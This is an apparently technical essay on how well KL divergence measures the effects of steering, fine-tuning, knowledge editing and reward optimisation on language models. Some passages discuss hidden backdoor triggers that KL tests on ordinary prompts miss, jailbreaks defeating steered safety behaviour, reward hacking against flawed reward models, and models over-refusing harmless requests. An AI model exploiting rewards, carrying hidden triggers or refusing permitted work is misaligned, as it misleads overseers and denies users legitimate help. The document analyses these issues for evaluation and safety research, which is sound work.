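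Measurements in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that training partly concentrates on early choices. In the models trained on mathematics, the average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher again near the end. The Qwen team links the early peak to the choice of approach. But individual answers varied a lot and had high divergence at scattered points throughout, so checking only the opening tokens would miss important changes.

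The team also looked at how uncertain the original model had been at the positions that changed most. In the trained version that changed fewer positions, these were mostly positions where the original model was unsure of the next token. The version trained with DAPO also changed predictions the original model had been confident about. It is therefore sensible to look for changes where the original model was unsure, but looking only there can miss some.

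With an agent, the consequences extend beyond the text. An agent is software in which a model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and receives the results before choosing again. The divergence of a whole run is the sum over the model's choices. The environment adds nothing to this sum, because its response to an action doesn't depend on which model chose it.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and an intervention raises the probability that it deletes the only backup from 1% to 10%. The KL divergence from this change is 0.14 nats, the same as if the intervention had raised the probability of choosing a particular file name from 1% to 10%. Every later action may depend on whether the backup still exists, but the total divergence stays at 0.14 nats if the original and modified models would respond in the same way to each later situation.

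The best remedy is to compare what the agents have done by the end of each run. A developer can record whether each task succeeded and whether the agent did anything irreversible. The developer can also set a separate limit on the probability of irreversible actions, since a KL budget on the agent's text can't distinguish them from harmless ones.

### Equal divergence with unequal effects

Comparing interventions at the same KL divergence is fairer than comparing them at the same multiplier, but it doesn't make their effects equal.

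Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment was about whether the direction that best detects a property in a model's activations is also the best direction for steering. A common steering direction, the mean difference, is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. A good detector also needs to allow for how much activations vary among answers of the same kind. They combined the two ideas in a family of directions:

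$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ takes full account of the variation within groups, while a very large one gives the mean difference. They tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference.

They tried each direction at six strengths and measured the KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, with the original model first. Divergence grows with the square of a small push, so they estimated the effect at the exact budget by drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements, with the square root of the KL on the horizontal axis. The budget was the divergence that the mean difference produced at one chosen strength. For truthfulness, they measured the effect as the change in the gap between the log-probability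 of the true answer and that of the most likely false one:

| Model | KL on neutral text (nats) | Effect of the mean difference (nats) | Effect of the best detector, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 21% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.0020 | 0.56 | 64% |

At the same KL, the best detector had at most about two thirds of the mean difference's effect. The result was similar when the KL budget ranged from a quarter of the original to four times the original. Across those budgets, the detector had 13% to 27% of the mean difference's effect on Llama and Qwen, and 61% to 72% on Gemma.

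Much of the gap arises because the detector points only partly in the same direction as the mean difference, and within the budget a push along it could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference. If only the part of the push along the mean difference affects truthfulness, the detector should have 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. This prediction is too high for Llama and Qwen and too low for Gemma, but it gives the right general pattern.

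The table also shows that divergence on neutral sentences is a poor guide to the change on the task. For a model choosing between two equally likely answers, changing their log-odds by 0.60 would produce a divergence of about 0.04 nats, more than 20 times the 0.0020 nats that the same steering produced on neutral text.

The ranking of directions varied between tests. For positive sentiment, the best detector worked about as well as the mean difference. In another test on truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt, made a small change to its layout and recalculated the directions. On Gemma, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, although the KL budget was slightly higher at 0.0026. The direction with the same $\lambda$ as the earlier detector now had 1.3 times the effect of the mean difference.

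Sadeghi and Becker note the limits of a budget measured on neutral text, and also that a change in the gap between answers need not change which answer the model gives. Both limitations matter for anyone using their figures to choose a steering method. Their finding that directions with equal KL on neutral text can have very different effects is well supported, because it doesn't depend on which direction has the larger effect.

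A random direction is still a useful control when its divergence matches that of the direction being tested. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* argues that matching the vectors' lengths isn't enough, because a random direction usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one of the same length. It instead adjusts the random vector's length until the average divergences match. *Neural FOXP2* describes a similar control using KL, to check whether a gain comes from the chosen neurons or would follow from any disturbance of that size.

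### Matching interventions on the same input

Measuring KL on the inputs used to judge an intervention can give much closer agreement. With sparse autoencoders, more than one combination of features can represent the same activations, so there are several ways to intervene on the same features. Zhang and colleagues took one such intervention as a reference, rescaled an alternative to the same strength, and compared how the two affected the model's choice between "is" and "are".

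The researchers first matched the reference and alternative interventions by the total length of their vectors. On 304 new inputs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the interventions' effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits. The reference intervention reversed the model's preference in 175 cases. The alternative failed to do so in 11 of these and reversed one preference that the reference had not. When the researchers instead matched the KL divergence on each input, the average difference fell to 0.021 logits and both interventions reversed the same preferences.

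Matching KL did not always work best. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average gap was 0.047 with matched KL but 0.012 when the vectors' lengths were matched separately at each token. The alternative's vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the reference's, but their length was distributed differently across tokens, which a single multiplier can't correct. With so few inputs, this result is only suggestive.

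Matching KL on every input also requires knowing the outputs for that input in advance, so it is useful for analysis but can't set the strength of a deployed intervention. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more practical approach on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using alternatives built to differ more from the reference. They chose a single multiplier by matching the mean KL on other sentences. The average gap between the interventions fell from 0.876 to 0.704, but the gap grew on 216 of the 346 inputs.

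Researchers who compare methods at matched KL should therefore report which inputs they used and whether they matched KL on each input or only on average. Results at several budgets are more informative than results at one, since two methods may rank differently when the intervention is stronger.

### Inputs outside the test

The KL divergence measured on a set of test prompts doesn't limit how much the model can change on prompts unlike them. Suppose someone trains a model to behave exactly like the original unless the prompt contains a secret string of eight random letters. The divergence is zero on every prompt without the string, and there are about 209 billion possible strings, so tests on ordinary prompts will almost certainly never reveal the change.

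A KL budget also can't reveal a hidden trigger that was already in the original model. An intervention that left every probability unchanged would have zero divergence and preserve the trigger. The budget limits how far the new model departs from the original, so staying within it is reassuring only if the original was safe.

Some interventions do allow a limit for every possible input. A fixed steering vector added just before the last layer changes the logits by the same amounts whatever the prompt. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest of these changes. The variance of the changes can't exceed $R^2/4$, so the exact formula from the discussion of steering gives

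$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(d)\,ds\le\frac{R^2}{8}$$

If the vector raises or lowers every logit by at most 0.1, then $R$ is at most 0.2 and the divergence is at most 0.005 nats per token, even on untested prompts. Over 500 tokens, this bound still allows a total divergence of up to 2.5 nats.

The formula gives no such limit for training or for steering at earlier layers, because the change in the logits then depends on the prompt. A developer could instead run both models and use the original's probabilities whenever the token-level KL exceeds a set amount. This limits the KL at every token, but it roughly doubles the computation if the models are the same size.

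An ordinary change to a prompt can have an effect similar to that of a hidden trigger. When Huang and Liu set one neuron to zero, the average divergence over 12 wordings was 0.0021 nats if the prompt asked for a number from 1 to 30, and 3.4 nats, about 1,600 times as high, if it asked for a number from 1 to 40. In two examples with the wider range, the model's reply changed from 23 to 17. They chose this neuron partly because it had a large effect at 1 to 40 without changing the usual answer at 1 to 30, so most interventions will be less extreme. But this intervention would easily have passed a test that covered only the narrower range.

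Work on refusals shows the same problem in a more practical setting. Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé designed or adapted five steering methods to make models refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. They then tested the steered models on plain harmful requests and on the same requests with a jailbreak, a passage written to get round a model's safeguards.

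The table gives the results for the mean-difference method. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text:

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before and after | With a jailbreak, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.95, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.77 |
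| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.60, 0.44 |

On plain harmful requests, the five steering methods changed the safety score by −0.10 to +0.05. With a jailbreak, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. Most of the methods also had little effect on general knowledge and arithmetic, so a developer who tested only those and the plain requests could easily have concluded that steering was safe.

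Goyal and Daumé didn't measure KL, so their results don't show the divergence on either kind of prompt. But a KL test that left out jailbreaks would have the same weakness as their tests on plain requests. A budget for a safety-critical model should set a separate limit for adversarial prompts, because averaging them with thousands of ordinary prompts would hide the problem again.

### Large divergence from harmless rewording

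Conversely, a high KL does not prove that a change is serious. Suppose a model opens 95% of its replies with "Sure" and 5% with "Certainly", and an intervention swaps the two percentages. The divergence is 2.65 nats, about 120 times that of the edit that changed 17 to 15, although nothing of substance has changed.

Small changes in word preference can also add up. If the original model chooses "however" over "but" 90% of the time, and an intervention makes the two equally likely, each choice adds 0.51 nats. Twenty such choices in a long report add about 10 nats, as much as Ziegler and colleagues allowed for making a whole continuation cheerful. Formatting changes can add less divergence, because early choices often determine later ones. Once a response has started a bulleted list, both models will probably continue it, so most of the divergence comes from the first bullet.

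Some of the divergence in trained models seems to come from presentation. The Qwen team links the small rise near the end of answers to changes in how the model formats its answer and when it stops. But a developer can't remove such effects by ignoring a list of harmless words, because the same word can be a trivial choice in one sentence and start a different argument in another. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most frequent words at positions with high divergence, though most of its occurrences had almost no divergence.

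KL can also fail to show when an intervention has stopped doing anything useful. One researcher searched for many steering vectors that produce the same behaviour and plotted each vector's KL divergence and length. For vectors that made a model write code or comply with harmful requests, the KL plots seemed to show where the vectors stopped having a meaningful effect. For vectors about aliens and science problems, they didn't, and the length plots were more helpful. The researcher called the KL plots slightly misleading and wasn't sure why, but noted that they covered only the last token position. This observation is informal, but it is a good reason to read some of the outputs before trusting a plot.

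A developer can separate substance from wording by grouping responses by meaning before comparing the models. Suppose both models answer a medical question, and a grader records whether each response recommends seeing a doctor. If the share that does falls from 90% to 88%, the divergence between the verdicts is only 0.002 nats, even if the divergence between the full responses is 10 nats. By the chain rule, the remaining 9.998 nats come from differences among responses with the same verdict. Those differences may be harmless, but they could include something the grader wasn't asked to look for, such as a wrong dose. Reporting the two percentages is usually clearer than reporting their KL divergence, because a reader can judge directly whether a fall of 2 points matters.

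This approach requires knowing which categories to check. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji, 2026) describes a way to look for changes that nobody specified in advance. The software gives the original and changed models the same prompts, compares their responses and writes descriptions of how they differ. It then tests each description statistically.

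The software reliably found known changes that Pope and colleagues had added to a model. In models that had been through reasoning training, knowledge editing and unlearning, it found both intended and unexpected changes. It reported no differences when the prompts didn't bring out the change, which avoids false alarms but means that a report of no differences applies only to the prompts tested.

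## How well divergence predicts forgetting and side effects

When a developer trains a finished model on a new task, the model often gets worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and experiments on it provide the best evidence for KL divergence as a measure of side effects. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that the divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much old ability a model loses. If so, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability, which is impossible for a large model.

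### The case for KL

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings. They tested the language models on six older benchmarks, which covered skills including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

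Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task and left scores on the old tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with large losses on the old tasks, especially after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

The KL divergence KL(original ‖ trained), averaged over the new task's prompts, was the best predictor of forgetting under both kinds of training. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

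Large models are expensive to train hundreds of times, so the team also built a small version of the problem. They taught a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network answered the second task with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. With about 500 results per training method, including checkpoints saved partway through training, they compared several possible predictors:

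| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL, changed model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted | 0.34 |

The paper overstates its result when it says that none of the alternatives approaches the original-first KL, since KL in the other order reaches 0.93. But the table is good evidence for measuring a model's outputs rather than its weights. Including checkpoints may have raised all of these figures, because divergence and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues. That can't fully explain the high figures for KL, though, because weight changes also accumulate during training and they predicted forgetting poorly.

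The digit task also let the team change the divergence without changing the accuracy. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The closest network that is always correct gives each even digit 20%, and its KL(changed ‖ original) is 0.105 nats. A network that always answers "0" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.71 nats.

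Shenfeld and colleagues trained networks on two arbitrary sets of correct labels. At the same accuracy, the two sets caused different amounts of forgetting, but forgetting plotted against KL followed the same curve for both. Labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the team deliberately lowered the divergence and forgetting fell as predicted.

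### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it has just written. Each update makes the successful ones more likely, so the model moves towards answers it already sometimes gives. The examples used in supervised training often come from another model or a person, and can be very different from anything the original model would write.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, repeated updates lead to the always-correct model with the least changed-first KL among those the network can represent. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack, so it supports the explanation but does not guarantee the result for them.

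Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning's benefit came from learning from mistakes, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. On the chemistry task, one model was trained only on its own correct answers and another on right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether they included wrong ones.

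In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same conclusion. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 38.5 points, whereas training with GRPO raised them by 0.2. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without running full reinforcement learning.

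A simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues suggests when this advantage might disappear. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. The reinforcement learning objective moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while the supervised objective reduced the overlap with the old peak by 12 percentage points. When the starting distribution had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more, losing 70 points compared with 64 for the supervised objective. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the two-peak version when the new task was far enough from the model's starting point. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that the disturbance to old knowledge is exponentially small when the peaks are well separated.

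### Tests on other tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues also checked whether KL predicted forgetting in their own experiments, and the relationship was much weaker. The table gives the KL with the original model first, followed by the average number of points lost on other tasks. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and "outside answers" means fine-tuning on those of a 70-billion-parameter model:

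| Model and new task | Own answers | Outside answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
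| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting across all 18 results is 0.52. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six rows, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. Without GRPO, the correlation across the remaining 12 results falls to about 0.37. Most of the evidence for KL therefore comes from the large gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

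The amount of forgetting at a given KL also varied widely between tasks. Llama lost nothing after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles at a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after training on its own general-knowledge answers at a KL of 3.0. The team estimated each KL from only 100 examples, and differences in response length may explain part of the gap. But a KL limit that worked for the puzzles would have been far too loose for the general-knowledge questions.

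Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the claim on models that learned new facts from documents. One collection contained 5,000 invented news articles and the other 3,226 biomedical documents. They compared several training methods and measured the average KL per token on the training material. The table shows the correlation between this figure and the amount of forgetting:

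| Model | Training documents | Loss in instruction following | Loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations were positive for the news articles, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents. Each correlation covers only a few training methods, so the exact values mean little. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less forgetting to predict. Even so, a developer who used KL to choose between these methods would often have chosen badly.

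A KL penalty produced similarly uneven results. In models trained on the news articles, it reduced the drop in mathematics scores from 13.4 points to 1.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 25.4 to 22.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version. For Llama, the penalty increased the drop in instruction-following scores from 17.1 points to 20.4.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually did the most damage to skills that had improved most in the later stages of the original model's training, such as instruction following and mathematics. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. These earlier gains are a better guide to which abilities a model will lose than a single KL figure, which doesn't distinguish between abilities.

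These results support using KL to decide when to stop training with a given method on a given task. A developer can save several checkpoints, measure the divergence and the loss of old abilities at each one, and choose a stopping point from the resulting curve. If the method or task changes, the developer needs to measure the curve again.

### Measuring on the old tasks

*RL's Razor* measures divergence on the new task, but the inequalities that limit changes in behaviour apply to the prompts on which the divergence was measured. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use Pinsker's inequality to limit the loss on an earlier task:

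$$|\text{change in average score}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac12 HK}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and $K$ is the average KL per token on the earlier task, measured on responses from the model before the new training. If scores range from 0 to 1, responses have at most 500 tokens, and the average KL is 0.0001 nats per token, the average score can change by at most 16 percentage points. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound for held-out prompts, but it is twice as large as the one Pinsker's inequality gives.

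Neither bound applies to KL measured on the new task. Luo and colleagues argue that this KL is a good substitute only when the new and old tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and the analysis of financial charts. Models trained with reinforcement learning also forgot a great deal. GRPO's KL penalty, measured on the current task, didn't prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

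They suspect that some earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they used datasets released two to seven years before the model. The model might have seen similar material in its original training, which would make those abilities easier to keep. This is plausible, and a good reason to include recent material in a test for forgetting.

Developers often no longer have the data from earlier tasks. For such cases, Luo and colleagues propose discouraging changes to the weights that moved most during those tasks. They use this movement in place of the Fisher information, which takes more compute, and report less forgetting at three model sizes. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, which found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, because a quantity can be a poor predictor across many training runs and still be useful to restrict within one.

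Even KL measured on the old tasks may not correctly rank models by how much they forget. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as *RL's Razor* on questions from the same science dataset. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger KL on the old tasks than the supervised model, but kept more of its old ability. This is compatible with the bounds, which limit how much a score can change but don't require a larger divergence to cause a larger loss.

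Their explanation is that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads that the original model relied on. Attention heads are the parts of a network that combine information from different positions in the text. The reinforcement learning model still used about 68% of the original set, compared with 52% for the supervised model. But reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods applied separately to the original model. It also covers only one model, so it is weak evidence against KL in general.

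### Changes that accuracy scores miss

Accuracy is the usual alternative to KL, but it can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a developer compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and both versions answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If 60 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, at least 12% of the answers changed. These changes don't cancel out in KL, but KL can't replace a count of changed answers, because a small shift in probabilities can change the answer when the top two are nearly tied.

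Averaging benchmark scores can hide changes in the same way. In the experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the news articles raised one reasoning score by 6.5 points and lowered a knowledge score by 7.8. The average of the two fell only from 41.1 to 40.4.

The problem is worse when the score depends on matching a particular answer. Researchers who edit facts in a model want high locality, which means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined three common ways to measure it:

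- **Exact match** requires every token of a reference answer to be the model's top choice.
- **Token accuracy** gives the model the reference answer up to each point and counts how often it predicts the next token.
- **Contrast accuracy** checks only whether the model still finds the correct answer more likely than the one introduced by the edit.

On a widely used set of factual questions, an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the reference answer only 33% of the time. Its exact-match score was just 0.5% even on the questions where it agreed, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Where it disagreed, its token accuracy was still 37.6%. A model given "Massachusetts", for example, can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the question. Contrast accuracy has the opposite weakness from exact match, since it misses any change that doesn't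 make the edited-in answer more likely than the original one.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the model with itself before and after the edit. They measure the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the first token after the question, with the original model's distribution as the first argument. They also measure top-$k$ overlap, the share of the original model's $k$ most likely tokens that are still among the edited model's $k$ most likely. If four of the original top five tokens are still in the top five after the edit, the overlap is 80%. With $k=1$, the average overlap is the share of questions on which the top prediction stays the same.

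The first test of these measures used MEMIT, which edits many facts at once by adding a calculated change to a few weight matrices. The test varied the weight of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing unrelated knowledge by a factor of 10,000. On a set of counterfactual edits, weakening the penalty raised the KL from 0.015 to 0.55 nats and cut the share of unchanged top predictions from 95.4% to 74.1%. Contrast accuracy stayed between 87.1% and 89.7% throughout, so by that measure the penalty would have seemed hardly to matter.

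### Comparing editing methods

Liu and colleagues then used ten editing methods to make 2,000 edits to the Llama model. The table shows seven of them on the factual questions:

| Method | Score on edited facts | Token accuracy on unrelated facts | KL (nats) | Top prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 38.1% | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
| RECT | 91.8% | 43.3% | 0.58 | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
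| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| WISE | 40.6% | 39.3% | 1.75 | 53.1% |
| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
| PMET | 93.2% | 47.8% | 2.29 | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 71.0% | 36.7% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

AdaEdit and PMET had the highest token accuracy on questions about unrelated facts, although they changed the model's top prediction on more than 86% of them. Nine of the ten methods scored higher than the unedited model. One likely reason is that the edits taught the model to give short answers in the dataset's style, which match the reference answers better whether or not the model kept its knowledge.

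The new measures also ranked the methods more consistently across the two datasets. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for unchanged top predictions, but 0.28 for exact match and −0.09 for the remaining accuracy score (contrast accuracy on one dataset and token accuracy on the other).

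For MEMIT, all the penalty settings ranked in the same order by KL and by the share of unchanged top predictions on both datasets. When different methods were compared, the two rankings sometimes differed. On the factual questions, WISE left the most top predictions unchanged but ranked seventh of ten on KL, which could happen if a minority of questions had very large shifts. WISE also learned very few of the new facts, so it isn't a good editing method regardless of these rankings.

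These experiments show that KL detects changes that accuracy misses, but not how well it predicts harm to users. Each measure was judged by how closely it tracked the weight of MEMIT's penalty, which is designed to limit internal changes on unrelated inputs. Close tracking shows that a measure is sensitive, but a large shift could still be harmless. All of the new figures also cover only the first token of the answer.

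### Edits that spread to similar wording

The choice of unrelated questions matters as much as the choice of measure. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that edits tend to spread to prompts that share words with the edited one, even when the meaning is different.

They first tested how models represent such prompts internally. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence with much of the same wording but a different meaning. A model passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third. Failures were less common in later layers but occurred throughout the models. Training a model to follow instructions helped mainly in later layers, and even models trained specifically to compare meanings failed on the harder examples.

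The design of MEMIT and similar methods makes it easy to see how this could spread an edit. If the method adds a matrix $\Delta$ to a layer's weights, an input with the internal representation $k$ has that layer's output shifted by $\Delta k$. For two prompts with representations $k$ and $k'$,

$$\|\Delta k-\Delta k'\|\le\|\Delta\|\,\|k-k'\|$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, relative to its length. The closer the two representations are, the closer the two shifts have to be. An edit to one prompt therefore also changes the layer's output for a similarly worded one, unless the method specifically protects it.

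Suppose a developer edits a model's answer to "Where does Anna Keller work?" The edit should also change the answer to "Which company employs Anna Keller?" but not to "Where does Anna Keller's brother work?", even though the question about her brother is closer to the original wording. A KL test on random encyclopedia sentences would probably include neither question. The developer can write test questions like the one about her brother by changing one or two words in each edited prompt.

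## Whether a budget stops a model from exploiting a flawed reward

A reward model is most reliable on text like the samples that people judged, which is partly why Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty. Training can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. A model that stays near the original writes mostly familiar responses, so a KL budget should limit how far it can exploit these errors. In many experiments it does, but the protection depends on how large the rare errors are, which KL doesn't measure.

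### How true reward rises and then falls

Collecting people's ratings throughout training is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on pairs of responses that the larger model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the true reward as the language model moved away from the original.

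They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, measured with the changed model first, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$\alpha$ mainly sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at 4 nats, and by 16 nats the output is no better than the original model's. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL at which the true reward peaks.

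Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats, then successfully used it to predict results up to about 10. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher true reward, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be far too loose for a worse one. The size of the language model mattered less, and versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL.

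For a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy's score but not the true reward, so its effect on true reward was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a budget helps only when it stops training near the peak in true reward, and the developer has to find that peak by measuring quality in some other way.

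*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but didn't prevent the decline.

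### Why equal KL can mean unequal exploitation

Mroueh's formula for the divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling follows from looking at ranks. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's responses that it beats. A single response is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ has probability density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between these two distributions is

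$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\ln u$ under the new density is $-1/n$. Best-of-$n$ doesn't favour any response over another of the same rank, so by the chain rule this is the whole divergence. Ties between scores can only lower it. The bound rises from 1.84 nats for $n=16$ to 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimise. When they plotted true reward against the proxy's score instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL is not suitable for comparing how much different methods have optimised. A KL limit based on best-of-$n$ experiments could stop reinforcement learning long before its true reward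 peaks.

Best-of-$n$ also can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely, because the response must first appear among the $n$ samples. Its KL divergence doesn't measure this protection. With $n=16$, a one-in-a-million response can reach a probability of at most 16 in a million, but another intervention with the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats could raise it to about 17%.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-$n$ can nevertheless come close to the best model that a KL budget allows. The result holds for long outputs in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward is a sum of local scores. The number of samples $n$ has to grow exponentially with output length, and a budget of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens requires about 22,000. The result limits only the divergence per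 token, which can still add up to a large difference between whole responses. It doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues' experiments, because reinforcement learning in practice doesn't find the best model.

### How much budget the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate a larger budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much larger. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer has $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats. The largest possible gain in true reward satisfies

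$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

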